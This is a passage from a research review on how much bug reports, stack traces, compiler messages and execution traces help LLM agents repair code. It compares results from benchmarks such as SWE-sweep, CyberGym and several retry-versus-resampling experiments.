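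Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3 32B, which repaired 41% of the bugs. Repairs were more likely to succeed in the 117 cases where several pieces of the report influenced the patch (an odds ratio of 2.07), and less likely in the 138 cases where a single piece dominated (0.40). In the remaining 64 cases, a fifth of the total, hiding any one piece changed nothing. The same information may have been elsewhere in the report, the fault may have been clear from the function itself, or the model may have memorized the fix.

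The stack trace was influential in 54 cases, and these repairs were more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.41). The odds ratio was almost the same for sentences that describe the bug (1.42). Repairs influenced by version information were less likely to succeed (0.61). These ratios barely changed when Ehsani and colleagues adjusted for bug difficulty. On the 71 Java bugs, a second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same tendency for stack traces, although they were influential in only 11 cases.

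In one failed repair, for the web framework Django, the model relied on a sentence that referred to an external page it couldn't open. Earlier, the report explained that the bug raised a `TypeError`, but the model's patch didn't address that error. The correct patch only had to add a check for it.

Four experienced developers also rated how important each section was for a repair in 100 of these reports. The correlation between their ratings and the model's "attention" averaged 0.60 for successful repairs and 0.34 for failed ones. People and models seem to benefit from much of the same evidence, at least when the model can't run anything.

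These associations don't show how many repairs would fail without the trace. Hiding a trace can change a patch without making it worse, and Ehsani and colleagues don't count how often it turned a correct patch into a wrong one. Reports with stack traces mostly concern crashes, which may be easier to repair even without a trace. The model also had the faulty function from the start, so it had little use for the file names and line numbers in a trace. If traces helped, it was probably because they gave the error type and message.

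### Why the studies disagree about error information

Error information ranked first in the analysis by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, accounting for about a third of the total. In the experiment by Bruno and colleagues, removing observed behaviour, which seems to be much the same information, had no clear effect. The two studies may be measuring different things, their agents may have recovered different amounts of missing information, or the rest of the report may have made up for the loss in only one study.

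The two studies categorize the contents of bug reports differently. In the first, "error information" includes plain descriptions of the failure, so hiding all of it can leave an agent with no account of what goes wrong. Bruno and colleagues spread the same content over several labels and never removed the summary and the observed behaviour together, so their agents always had some description of the failure.

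In the web shop, a full report might have the summary "The order export crashes when an order hasn't shipped", followed by the `AttributeError` message, the name of the function and a sentence about the expected file. If the report leaves out only the observed behaviour, the agent loses the message but still knows that the export crashes when an order hasn't shipped, and in which function. If it leaves out all error information, the agent may have little more than a request for a CSV file with one row per order. The agent loses more in the second case, but we can infer little from that about the value of the `AttributeError` message, because other error information is missing too.

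Bruno and colleagues have no separate label for stack traces. In one of their examples, they label the text of a warning as observed behaviour and the line of code that caused it as location. A pasted trace contains both kinds of information, so its value may be split between the two labels.

The studies also agree more than their rankings suggest. Implementation details, which ranked second in the study by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, overlap with the locations and suggested fixes that mattered most in the study by Bruno and colleagues, and neither study found that expected behaviour mattered much. Only Ehsani and colleagues separate a stack trace from a description of the bug. The ratios they report for the two are nearly equal, which suggests that a trace has some value of its own, but not that it is more useful than a good description.

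An agent that can reproduce the bug may not need the reporter's trace. This could explain why removing the observed behaviour had so little effect in the experiment by Bruno and colleagues, where the report still included the steps to reproduce. It can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, since the agent used by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig could run code too. But that agent had 30 steps instead of 75, and its reports often lacked up to three kinds of information at once, so some would have lost both the error and the steps to reproduce it.

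Other experiments show that agents don't recover all the information they could by running code. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about the calls that led to the fault. In most cases where it was possible, this information came from a stack trace. The agents could run code and had up to 120 steps, yet the added information raised their success across the models and benchmarks tested. Error traces helped much more than the lists of calls that the researchers recorded for bugs without such a trace, but the two groups consist of different bugs. The traces came from the hidden tests and included the surrounding source code, so they may have contained more than an agent could get by rerunning the reporter's example.

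*FORECAST*, a tool described in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), compares runs of passing and failing tests to infer how a failure came about, and adds the explanation to the bug report. Across five agents with Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised the share of resolved issues from 48.5% to 70.9%. An explanation taken from a different issue brought no gain. Even agents that already ran the same tests improved, so an agent can evidently have a failing test and still miss much of what running it could reveal. However, FORECAST's explanations contain more than an ordinary stack trace, so the result doesn't show that a trace alone would have helped as much. Agents can also gather such evidence without a test from the developers. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) writes its own tests to reproduce a bug, and resolved 59.4% of issues on SWE-bench Pro, against 50.5% for mini-swe-agent.

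The remaining possibility is that one clue can replace another. A stack trace adds little to a report that already names the faulty function and explains how to change it. All 65 reports in the removal experiment by Bruno and colleagues included a location and a suggested fix, but more than 70% of the full set of 441 had no suggested fix. A trace could therefore matter more in an ordinary report than in these unusually complete ones.

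The removal experiment gives only weak evidence of such substitution. Removing the location multiplied the odds of success by 0.78, and removing the suggested fix multiplied them by 0.65. If the two effects were independent, removing both would multiply the odds by 0.78 × 0.65, or 0.51. The actual figure was 0.42, a somewhat larger loss, as one would expect if each clue could partly replace the other. But the confidence interval, 0.29 to 0.61, includes 0.51, so two independent, moderate effects would explain the result just as well. Nobody has done the same calculation for stack traces in these reports.

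The data therefore rule out the idea that error information stops mattering as soon as an agent can run code. But the two studies differ in both the breadth of the category and the other clues in the report, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to their disagreement. To separate the two, an experiment would have to remove only the stack trace and keep the description of the failure, in reports with and without a location and a suggested fix. It would also have to repeat the comparison with an agent that can't run code.

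## Adding information in steps, from no report to a stack trace

The experiments that shorten bug reports still give the agent some description of the problem. Other benchmarks first give agents only the code, then test them on the same bugs with file names, an issue report or a stack trace. The results show how much each addition helps.

### Looking for bugs without a report

In *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, an agent receives a whole repository and has to find and fix as many bugs as it can, without being told what they are or where to look. The researchers collected bugs that developers had fixed after someone reported them, and for each project picked a version in which many of these bugs coexisted. This gave 4,068 bugs in 100 repositories, including those of NumPy and pandas. Hidden tests from the developers' fixes determine which bugs the agent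 has repaired.

An agent can recognise a bug only if something shows that the behaviour is wrong, such as documentation that the code contradicts. Three models therefore judged each candidate three times, and the researchers kept only the bugs that all three models accepted every time. Four people checked a sample of 50, and in 98% of cases three of the four agreed with the models. The bugs may still be hard to notice, because the judges already knew which bug they were judging, and a contradiction is much easier to see once someone has pointed it out.

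The agents ran in the mini-swe-agent loop with up to 1,000 steps per repository. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs, or about 190. Claude Opus 5, which had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified with the same kind of loop, fixed 1.3%. The simple loop doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because on a subset of the repositories Sol fixed 2.9% of the bugs with it and 1.6% in OpenAI's own Codex system. Sol fixed 13.4% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines of code, but only 1.2% in those with more than 500,000.

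Reading was the most common kind of action for three of the four models whose runs Lieret and colleagues analysed, and Opus 5 opened an average of 159 files per repository. Depending on the model, only 17% to 28% of the files an agent changed were also part of a developer's fix for one of the known bugs.

Finding the right file often wasn't enough either. After 140 actions, Sol had read 18.5% of the files that needed a known fix and edited 6.2% of them, but had fixed all the known bugs in only 1.7%. The project's own tests don't expose these bugs, so an agent has no failing test to guide it unless it writes one. In nineteen runs, the agent undid some of its own work and ended with fewer bugs fixed than at an earlier point. It couldn't see the hidden tests that would have shown the loss.

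Further attempts helped only a little. On the five repositories with the most bugs, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, fixed 1.6% of the bugs in one run. After ten runs in a row, each starting from the previous patch, it had fixed 3.5% in total.

### What is wrong and where it is

Lieret and colleagues repeated the test on 20 of the repositories, with 684 bugs in total, and gave the agents more information. Except where noted in the table, each run covered all the bugs in a repository, about 34 on average.

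| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Lines to change, one run per bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue texts and lines to change | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue texts and lines to change, one run per bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Telling Sol what was wrong helped far more than telling it where the problem was. The issue texts alone raised its success rate by 70.5 percentage points, and the line numbers alone raised it by 14.4. The line numbers added only 2.8 points when Sol already had the issue texts, but the issue texts added 58.9 points when it already had the line numbers.

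Exact line numbers remove most of the uncertainty about a fault's location, which Adnan and Kuhn measure in bits. But they don't show what the code should do differently. In the web shop export that writes every date one day early, the faulty line looks reasonable to an agent that knows only which line to change. An agent told that the dates are a day early knows what to look for, and it can find the line by following the export through the code. Many of the bugs in SWE-sweep are of this kind. The largest group, 41.3%, makes the program return wrong output.

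The scoring may exaggerate the difference in the shared runs. A repair counts only if the project's original tests still pass, so one broken test cancels every repair in that run. An agent that knows 34 places to change, but not why, has to guess at many of the changes and can easily break something.

The runs with a single bug each give the clearest comparison, because a bad guess can spoil only one repair. Sol fixed 39.2% of the bugs when given only the lines, and 87.3% when also given the issue text. Lieret and colleagues didn't test the issue text alone with one run per bug, so the table doesn't show how much the lines contributed to the 87.3%.

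Some issue texts also include a stack trace, a function name or a suggested fix beyond a description of the problem, and the experiment doesn't separate these from the rest. Bruno and colleagues labelled a set of reports and found that few named the file to change, but most had steps to reproduce the bug. If the issues in SWE-sweep are similar, stated file names can explain little of Sol's 75.3%. Steps to reproduce could explain much more, since they let an agent observe the failure directly.

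The 75.3% gain therefore comes from ordinary issue reports, which usually help an agent in several ways. A report that says only "Export gives an error" would probably bring a much smaller gain.

### A few files or the whole project

*Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents with and without reports, but always gave them the names of the files the developers had changed. The agents also received a list of bug types to look for. Most tasks were based on a single known fix, so the agents had far less to deal with at once than in SWE-sweep.

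The issue report still made a large difference. On a subset of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 59% with the report and 26% without it, while GLM-5.2 resolved 58% and 17%. When the models had to find the problem themselves, the gap between them widened from one percentage point to nine.

The researchers then gave GLM-5.2 more files to review, without a report:

| Files to review | Tasks resolved |
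|---|---|
| Only the files that the developers changed | 15.0% |
| 5 more files | 15.0% |
| 10 more files | 12.5% |
| 20 more files | 10.0% |
| All source files | 2.5% |

All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test had only about 40 tasks. If so, the number of repairs fell from six to one. The trend is plausible, but the size of the drop is uncertain. A smaller test also supports the trend. In two libraries with ten known bugs each, GLM-5.2 fixed none of the 20 bugs when it reviewed the whole library at once, and three when it worked through a few files at a time.

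Location therefore matters more when the agent has no report, because a report mentions names and behaviour that the agent can search for. Without one, it has to examine each piece of code for anything that might be wrong, and a shorter list of files saves much of that work.

SWE-sweep gives credit only for fixing the bugs on its list, so an agent can score low even if its other changes fix real bugs. To try to count these other fixes, Li and colleagues had each model write a test for every bug it reported fixing, and a second model judged whether the tests exposed real bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved only 20% of the 400 main tasks, but in 75% of them its tests supported every bug it reported fixing. Human experts compared the valid bugs with the known ones and found an overlap of 48% for Claude Opus 4.8 and less than 10% for GPT-5.5.

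An agent without a report can thus do useful work on bugs that nobody asked about. That helps in a general review of the code, but if the user needs one particular failure to stop, the agent has still pursued the wrong goal.

### From a description to the relevant code

An agent can also know what is wrong but fail because it hasn't read the right code. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by keeping the issue text the same and varying which parts of the repository a repair agent could see. Its reference was the code that strong models had read in different runs that solved the issue. After some additions and checks by hand, this code averaged 1,578 lines in about four files.

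The agent repaired 59.7% of 150 bugs when it could see all of this code, but only 4.7% when it had the same issue text with randomly chosen code. A description of the problem is therefore of little use without the code it refers to. The agents in SWE-sweep could search the whole repository, and the issue texts probably helped them so much because they made it clear what to search for as well as what to fix.

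Seeing only part of the relevant code may not be enough for an agent to fix a bug. In a separate test on easier bugs, the success rate stayed low when the agent saw a quarter or half of the relevant sections, but rose sharply at three quarters. Once the agent could see that much, adding irrelevant code did little harm. On harder bugs, the amount of visible code made much less difference, presumably because the agent often couldn't write the repair even when it had all the code it needed.

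Zhang and colleagues also tested how well agents find this code on their own. They asked five general-purpose coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to list the five sections each considered most relevant. The agents found about two thirds of the relevant files, but only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines.

Despite the low figure for lines, the repair agent still fixed 41% to 50% of the bugs when it could see only the sections that one of these agents had chosen. Which lines an agent finds seems to matter more than how many. The successful runs used as the reference had probably read a good deal of code they didn't need, which would make the figure look worse than it is.

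### A stack trace as a separate step

None of these experiments adds a stack trace by itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, do so in a benchmark about security flaws. It has 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, and the agent has to show that a flaw exists by producing an input that makes the program crash. The input must crash the version with the flaw and leave the fixed version running. Agents can attempt each task at four levels of information:

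| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code with the flaw |
| 1 | The code and a written description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of the above and the stack trace of a crash that the flaw caused |
| 3 | All of the above, the developers' fix and the fixed code |

In the original experiments, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Its success rate was higher still at the two levels that included the stack trace. GPT-4.1 is now long out of date, so these results show the direction of the effect but little about its present size.

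The levels also don't separate what is wrong from where it is, because the level 1 descriptions generally give the flaw's approximate location as well as its type and cause. The stack trace at level 2 makes the location more precise, but the agent already has a good idea of where the flaw is.

Agents seldom seem to need that extra precision. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran small open models on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1. In almost every run they examined, including the failed ones, the model named the function with the flaw and correctly explained what was wrong. In the failed runs, the model didn't turn that explanation into a working input. The file names and line numbers in a stack trace would have given these models little new information, although the order of the calls might have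 helped.

Extra help with locating security flaws also seems to make agents only modestly better at repairing them. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, reports that three coding agents repaired about 88% of flaws when given the code change that had introduced the flaw, and 82% to 86% when they had to search the whole project. The two conditions had different numbers of trials, so they may not have covered the same flaws.

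Agents also succeeded less often when the correct repair was away from where the program crashed. This is consistent with agents relying on the crash site as a clue, but such flaws may also be harder for other reasons. For example, success rates were lower for larger repairs too.

### Current scores and unreliable tasks

According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, the best agents succeeded on about 20% of CyberGym's level 1 tasks when the benchmark came out in June 2025. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%.

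Companies mostly publish results for level 1 only, so the new scores don't show how much a stack trace helps current models. An agent that already solves 90% of the tasks when given a description can gain at most 10 percentage points from a trace, but weaker agents could gain more.

Scores from different sources can't fill the gap, because the software around the model has a large effect. Tencent (2026) reports that GLM-5.1 succeeded on 84.0% of the level 1 tasks in Tencent's multi-agent system. The same model scored 68.7% in Claude Code. If one company published a result for level 1 and another for level 2, a 15-point difference could come entirely from the agent systems. A fair comparison would need the same model and the same system at both levels.

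Some of the tasks are also faulty. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). A language model assessed each task twice, and experts settled the cases where the two assessments differed. In a blind check of 90 tasks where the assessments agreed, reviewers changed two labels.

The most common problem, in 205 tasks, was that the supposedly fixed version still contained a flaw that matched the description. An agent can find such a flaw and still fail, because its input crashes both versions. In another 110 tasks, the description and the developers' fix concerned a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

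An agent can also pass the test without finding the intended flaw, since the fixed version may repair several flaws. GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks at level 1, but 78.8% when Ding and Wu counted only passes with good evidence that the input had triggered the flaw in the crash report. These judgements came partly from a language model, and nobody has checked them independently.

The 110 tasks with the wrong description complicate any comparison between levels 1 and 2. GLM-5.3 passed 63.6% of them, compared with 90.0% of the tasks without a known inconsistency. In 28 of its 70 passes on these tasks, it triggered some other flaw, possibly because it followed the description. At level 2, the agent would also have seen the stack trace and could have noticed that it didn't match the description. Part of any gain from the trace would then come from correcting a false report rather than adding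 detail to a true one.

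## Error messages, compiler output and execution traces during repair

While an agent works, it also receives information about its own attempts, such as error messages, test results and the values of variables. Most controlled experiments on this feedback use short programs or proofs, where researchers can decide exactly what the model sees after each failure.

### The repair loop

The model writes code from the task description, and a surrounding program runs the code against tests. If a test fails, the surrounding program adds the failed code and a description of the failure to the prompt, and the model writes a corrected version. This repeats until the tests pass or the attempts run out.

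The model may be told only that the code failed, or it may be given the test's message or an execution trace. When the web shop's export returns two rows instead of three, a trace could show that `shipped_on` was `None` on the third pass through the loop and that the program then skipped the line that adds a row, but this detail helps only if the model can use it.

According to Adnan and Kuhn, *Self-Debugging* (2023), a method from Xinyun Chen and colleagues, showed that models can improve their code using execution results and their own explanations. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), by Olausson and colleagues, found that the gains from such repair were often modest after accounting for the compute it used.

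Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, compared three attempts in a feedback loop with three independent attempts at competition problems. Either way, the model could submit only one of its programs. GPT-4o solved 23.1% of the problems with the loop and 27.6% without it, while Llama 3.1 405B solved 35.4% with it and 32.9% without. Most models did best with simple feedback, either a bare verdict or the failed tests. When the feedback was more detailed, they changed their programs less between attempts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller changes are fine for simple bugs but a handicap on hard problems, where the model may need a different approach.

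### Fresh attempts as the control

A repair loop gives the model extra attempts as well as feedback, and extra attempts raise the success rate even without feedback. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, at least one of six independent attempts will be correct 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). A repair loop of six attempts that succeeded 60% of the time would triple the single-attempt rate but still do worse than six independent attempts without feedback.

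The right control is therefore resampling, in which the model receives the original prompt again, with no mention of the failure, for as many attempts as the repair loop allows. Both conditions use tests to select a correct program, so the comparison shows what the feedback contributes.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight more. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

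| What the retry prompt adds | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Nothing (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, and a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, retrying with the test output seems to add 12.2 percentage points over not retrying, but it is 6.1 points worse than resampling. The test output was also never significantly better than the bare notice, although it gave the failing input and the expected and actual values.

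Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model sticks too closely to the program it has just seen. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of the retries were nearly identical to it. With resampling, only 2% to 14% of attempts were nearly identical to the one before. Adding two solved examples from other tasks made no measurable difference, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the loss. Similarly, in the sharded conversations, a model's early answers could lower the quality of its later ones.

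Across six configurations from two model families, the penalty was smaller for better models, presumably because a good first attempt is a better starting point for a repair. The weakest model, which solved 20.1% of tasks on its first attempt, lost 13.8 points when shown the failed program with a bare notice, while the strongest lost only 1.9. Current frontier models are far stronger than any of these, so they may lose little or nothing.

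İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that test results can help a model when its prompt includes its failed code. The experiment used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. With only the failed program in the prompt, the models solved 8 cases. They solved 26 when İşcan added facts from running the program, and 11 when generic bullet points replaced those facts. Resampling also solved 26, so the facts made up for the harm done by the failed program but gave repair no advantage over starting again.

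This differs from Verma's result, where test output added almost nothing to a bare notice. İşcan's cases were harder and the models mostly smaller. The benefit of real facts also reversed in a small separate sample. Neither experiment suggests that small models should repair their programs rather than try again.

### Traces for wrong results

Adnan and Kuhn tested whether execution traces can help where ordinary error messages have failed. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. HumanEval has 164 short functions, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call a variety of software libraries. The third set has 175 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, where the model cannot see some of the tests.

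Each model first wrote a program and then had up to five attempts to repair it, guided by ordinary error messages. Assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and 100% on HumanEval. In earlier runs on BigCodeBench with related models, they made up only about half of all errors during repair. This suggests that models repair crashes more readily than wrong results, as expected if crashes point closer to the fault.

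Adnan and Kuhn then reran the models from scratch on the tasks that had ended in an assertion failure. The new loop also allowed a first attempt and five repairs. After a failed assertion, it returned the program with the recorded values in comments next to each line, plus the failing input and the expected and actual results. In the control condition, the model made six fresh attempts without feedback.

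| Tasks across the four models | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unsolved by the ordinary loop | 1,014 | 40 | 449 |
| Solved with fresh attempts | 227 | 20 | 29 |
| Solved with a trace of one failing test | 299 | 21 | 22 |
| Solved with traces of all failing visible tests | 261 | 18 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, the four models solved 29.5% of the remaining tasks with one trace, compared with 22.4% with fresh attempts. The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for the trace, but the counts for each model (93, 85, 63 and 58) add up to 299 of 1,014, which is 29.5%. Either figure is higher than the rate for fresh attempts. The two methods were nearly tied on HumanEval, and fresh attempts solved seven more tasks on LiveCodeBench, a difference that could easily be chance.

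The trace's advantage over fresh attempts on BigCodeBench grew with model size. With the smallest model, attempts given the trace solved 29% of the remaining tasks and fresh attempts solved 26%. With the largest, the figures were 27% and 16%. Larger models leave harder tasks unsolved, and Adnan and Kuhn suggest that these models tend to write the same wrong program again unless something new prompts a change. Verma's results for small models may therefore not apply to large ones.

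Across all of BigCodeBench, though, the gain is small. The models solved 78.4% of tasks when the ordinary loop was followed by the trace, and 76.8% when it was followed by fresh attempts.

Adnan and Kuhn also didn't rerun the ordinary loop on the tasks it had failed, and a second run would have solved some of them too. The result shows that feedback with a trace can beat no feedback, but not how much the trace adds to an error message.

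Models resubmitted failing code less often when they had a trace. On BigCodeBench, 28% of repairs in the ordinary loop were identical to the program that had just failed, compared with 8% with a trace. The share of repairs after which more tests passed rose from 13% to 17%. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, because the ordinary runs used for comparison seem to be the ones that had failed, and a run that keeps resubmitting the same code is bound to fail.

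### Traces compared with error messages

In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that included a failing test alone with prompts that also included an execution trace. They tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on faulty programs from three collections: student exercises, short Java functions and competition submissions.

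The study reports that traces improved the results in only two of the six combinations of model and dataset, both with GPT-4. On the Java functions, GPT-4 repaired 112 of 157 programs with traces and 104 without. On the competition programs, it repaired 266 of 456 with traces, only two more than without them. It repaired 287 when the prompt asked it to work through the execution itself.

That last result is surprising, because GPT-4 was poor at predicting traces. In a separate test, it predicted the whole trace exactly for 50% of working student programs and 26% of faulty ones, so an actual trace should have given it new information. Haque and colleagues conclude that traces can complement a model's reasoning, but only if the model can use them.

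The format may matter as well. In four of the six combinations Haque and colleagues tested, writing the values into the code as comments led to a lower share of correct fixes than giving a separate trace. Adnan and Kuhn got better results with a similar layout, but they kept only the first four and last two values of any variable that changed many times, so that a long loop couldn't fill the prompt.

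### Compiler messages

A compiler's message about a type error can include the two conflicting types and where the conflict appeared. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, tested how much of this detail helps. They put one type error into each of 60 small programs in Shplait, a language used mostly for teaching. In one program, they replaced `append`, which joins two lists, with `cons`, which adds a single item to a list.

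An agent then tried to repair each program ten times with each of four kinds of feedback. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, and a second used Claude Haiku 4.5, which repaired nearly every program until the researchers replaced all the names in the programs with meaningless letters.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
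| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| The types and one location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| The types and all expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

(Because of an error in the setup, the messages in the second condition sometimes included a location.)

The test-only condition gave the expected and actual values for the failed tests, which is much more informative than a bare pass or fail. Qwen still did better with a single line naming the conflicting types. A type error describes something closer to the cause of a bug than a test failure does. Most successful repairs needed only one edit, so the researchers think the messages mainly helped the model make a better first guess.

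Detail about location helped on average, even though it could mislead. In 21 of the 60 programs, the reported line was not the faulty one and was up to 44 lines away from it. The full list of locations was more likely than a single location to include the right expression, but the effect of location detail varied widely between bugs. For the `cons` error, Qwen succeeded in all ten runs with one location and in only two with the full list.

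A model may not need the error message to fix simple errors. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini tried to repair 50 Java programs that didn't compile. It repaired 47 when it saw the compiler's message and 46 when the prompt said only that the code was wrong. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a compiler's full message helps more than a bare failure notice, but the model did so well without the message that it had almost no room to improve. Nearly all the errors were in syntax, and GPT-4o-mini had also created them, so it may have found them unusually easy to spot.

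Feedback can also lead to fewer repairs than the bare notice. In the same experiment, comments that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the role of a human expert led to only 39 repairs. Lalonde and colleagues also repeated part of *FeedbackEval* (2025), a benchmark that compares kinds of feedback on faulty Python programs. GPT-4o repaired 60.4% of programs with test output, 57.5% with the bare notice and 54.1% with what the benchmark calls compiler feedback.

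That label is misleading, because the Python messages come from pylint, a tool that looks for likely mistakes and poor style without running the code. Pylint can find nothing relevant in a program that returns the wrong result. On real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, *FeedbackEval* reports a success rate of 34.9% with these messages and 43.5% with minimal feedback. Messages unrelated to the fault may distract the model from it.

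Rust has a strict compiler with unusually detailed messages, but the studies of Rust provide less evidence of how much those messages help. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark covering several languages, reports that feedback raised the share of correct programs by about 5 percentage points on average, and suggests that Rust's detailed messages are especially useful. It has no control in which the model samples again without feedback, so some of that gain could come from the extra attempt.

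Two systems that translate programs from C to Rust illustrate the risks of relying too heavily on compiler errors. Rust rejects code that refers to data after the program has discarded it. According to *AdaTrans* (2026), a model given only the raw error message typically copies the data, which may slow the program down or leave the underlying problem unsolved. *SafeTrans* (2025) found that models often got a translated program to compile but not to pass its tests.

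### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If a proof fails, Lean's error message can include the names involved, the expected and actual types, and the statement still to be proved. *OProver* (2026), a theorem-proving system, passes this text to the model unchanged because targeted repairs often depend on those details.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the effect of the message from that of the failed proof. They took one failed proof for each of 167 hard competition problems and gave Qwen3.6-27B four new attempts under each condition. They did the same for 137 of the problems with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in proofs. Some conditions used an error message from another problem, matched for length and general type. The table shows how many problems each model solved:

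| What the retry prompt contains | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Also a notice that an earlier proof failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and correct error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and another problem's message | 47 | 32 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and correct message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and another problem's message | 27 | 12 |

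Without the failed proof, Qwen solved 41 problems when given the correct error message and 33 when given a bare notice. The content of the message can't explain this gain, because Qwen did at least as well with a message from an unrelated problem. An error message may be hard to interpret without the proof it refers to.

When the prompt included the failed proof, the content of the error message did matter. Qwen solved 18 problems with the proof alone, 27 with a wrong message added and 40 with the right one. Most of the improvement came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version that the checker no longer accepts. The right message raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on these problems, but only from 10 to 15 on the other 117.

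The correct error message did not help DeepSeek-Prover. Its failed proofs often used names that had changed since it was trained. The message could identify a name as unknown, but the model may not have learned the new one.

Qwen copied its failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the prompt contained a failed proof of a different theorem, these rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6%, and both models did about as well as they did with only the notice. As in Verma's experiment, the harm came from a model's own failed attempt and not from unrelated material of the same kind.

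Li and Li also let the models continue for up to 64 attempts on 11 problems each. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it kept its recent failed proofs and their error messages, in about 23% when it kept only the proofs, and in 62.8% when it made fresh attempts. With so few problems, the gap between repair and fresh attempts could be chance for Qwen, but it was much clearer for DeepSeek-Prover, which succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts. Repair also required much longer prompts. Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), compared with 115 for a fresh attempt.

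These results come from fairly small models, and Qwen had its reasoning mode switched off. Li and Li cite Requena and colleagues (2026), who found that repeated refinement beat independent attempts. That system used frontier models, could search a library of known results, and managed what stayed in the context. Training can also help. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 260,000 failed proofs with their error messages and corrections. It repaired more proofs in a single attempt than the strongest open model they compared it with.

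### Agents that may not run the code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much running code helps agents repair real projects. They gave Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, with and without permission to run tests and scripts. To enforce the ban, they also left out the software each project needs to run.

Banning the two agents from running code lowered the resolve rate across both by only 1.25 percentage points, or about five of 400 repairs. It also cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its running time by about half. Under the ban, the agents still edited a correct file in more than 95% of cases. They often needed just one edit whether or not they could run the code, so later feedback had little to improve.

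When the agents could run code, between 81% and 100% of their unsuccessful patches had passed the checks the agents chose to run. If an agent misunderstands the bug, it can write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass. In the web shop, an agent that wrongly thinks unshipped orders don't belong in the file might test that they are absent.

This may explain why FORECAST, which draws on failing tests, improved repairs so much when Lin and colleagues found almost no benefit from running code. A test that exposes the real fault is more useful than being able to run any test. The models may also have memorised some fixes, which would hide part of the benefit of running code. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which they say was trained before SWE-bench Verified appeared. It resolved 10% of tasks with or without running code. But Verified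 is a selection from an older benchmark built on public code, so the model could still have seen some of the fixes.

### When feedback helps

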